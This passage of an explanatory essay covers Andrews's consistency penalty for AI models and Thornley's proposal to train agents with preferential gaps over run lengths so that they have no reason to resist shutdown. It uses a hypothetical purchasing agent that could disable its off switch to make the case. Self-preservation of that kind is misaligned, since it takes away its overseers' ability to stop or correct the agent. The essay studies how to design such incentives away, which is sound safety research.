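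Earlier tests give some idea of what the penalty would find. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 in decisions about risk, time, other people and food, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Those tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. He also cites work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, who found that models with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate. That gives developers a reason to care about coherence as evidence of accuracy.

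Andrews has to decide which choices ought to agree, which again depends on what counts as one agent. He recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a particular kind of forecaster, and testing for consistency only within that role. He would penalize a model that picked A under one wording of a problem and C under another, but he need not penalize one that picked A as a cautious buyer and C as a thrifty one.

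The penalty doesn't determine which preferences the model should have. Andrews emphasizes that a model could satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function. Training with the penalty alone might produce any consistent order, such as A–B–C or C–B–A, so the manufacturer would still need another signal that reflects how much he values punctuality.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

Thornley, who argued that the coherence theorems don't rule out preferential gaps, thinks some gaps would make AI systems safer. An agent that ranks every outcome will usually prefer either to be shut down or to keep running, which gives it a reason to interfere with the off switch. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

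Suppose the purchasing agent could run until Friday and place 10 good orders, or run until Monday and place 30. On Thornley's proposal, it has no preference between the two. It still prefers 11 good orders by Friday to 10 by Friday, so it has a reason to do its job well. But it also has no preference between 11 orders by Friday and 30 by Monday, so its lack of preference is a gap rather than indifference. An indifferent agent would prefer 11 orders by Friday to 30 by Monday, so it would have a reason to get itself shut down early.

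Now suppose the agent could disable its off switch, but doing so would take as much time as placing one good order. It would then have placed 9 good orders instead of 10 if someone shut it down on Friday anyway, and 29 instead of 30 if it ran until Monday. Disabling the switch might make it more likely to run until Monday, but the agent doesn't prefer that to stopping on Friday. For each length of time it might run, disabling the switch leaves it worse off. Thornley wants agents to reject any option of this kind. The argument assumes that interfering with the switch always uses time or resources the agent could have put toward its task. Otherwise, the agent might have no preference about whether to interfere.

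Thornley and his colleagues suggest training such an agent by putting it in the same situation many times and reducing its reward whenever it repeats a run length. The agent gets the most reward by varying how long it runs while doing its job as well as possible each time. Varied choices don't prove that the agent has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent might also vary its choices. A developer would still have to test whether a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it.

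Andrews's penalty could remove the gap that this training creates. Suppose the agent sometimes picks 30 orders by Monday over 11 by Friday, and at other times picks 10 by Friday over 30 by Monday. If each pick revealed a ranking, 10 orders by Friday would rank above 11 by Friday, though the agent prefers 11 to 10. Penalizing every such pattern would push the agent to rank outcomes of different lengths and to care when someone shuts it down. The developer could instead apply the penalty only to choices between outcomes of the same length, where Thornley has no objection to complete and transitive preferences.

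An agent with these gaps could still accept a series of swaps that left it worse off, as the purchasing agent could with suppliers D and E, unless it followed a rule such as Thornley's against taking an option worse than one it had turned down. A developer might accept some risk of such losses in exchange for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. The gaps wouldn't improve the agent's other aims, so it could still do harm before anyone switched it off.
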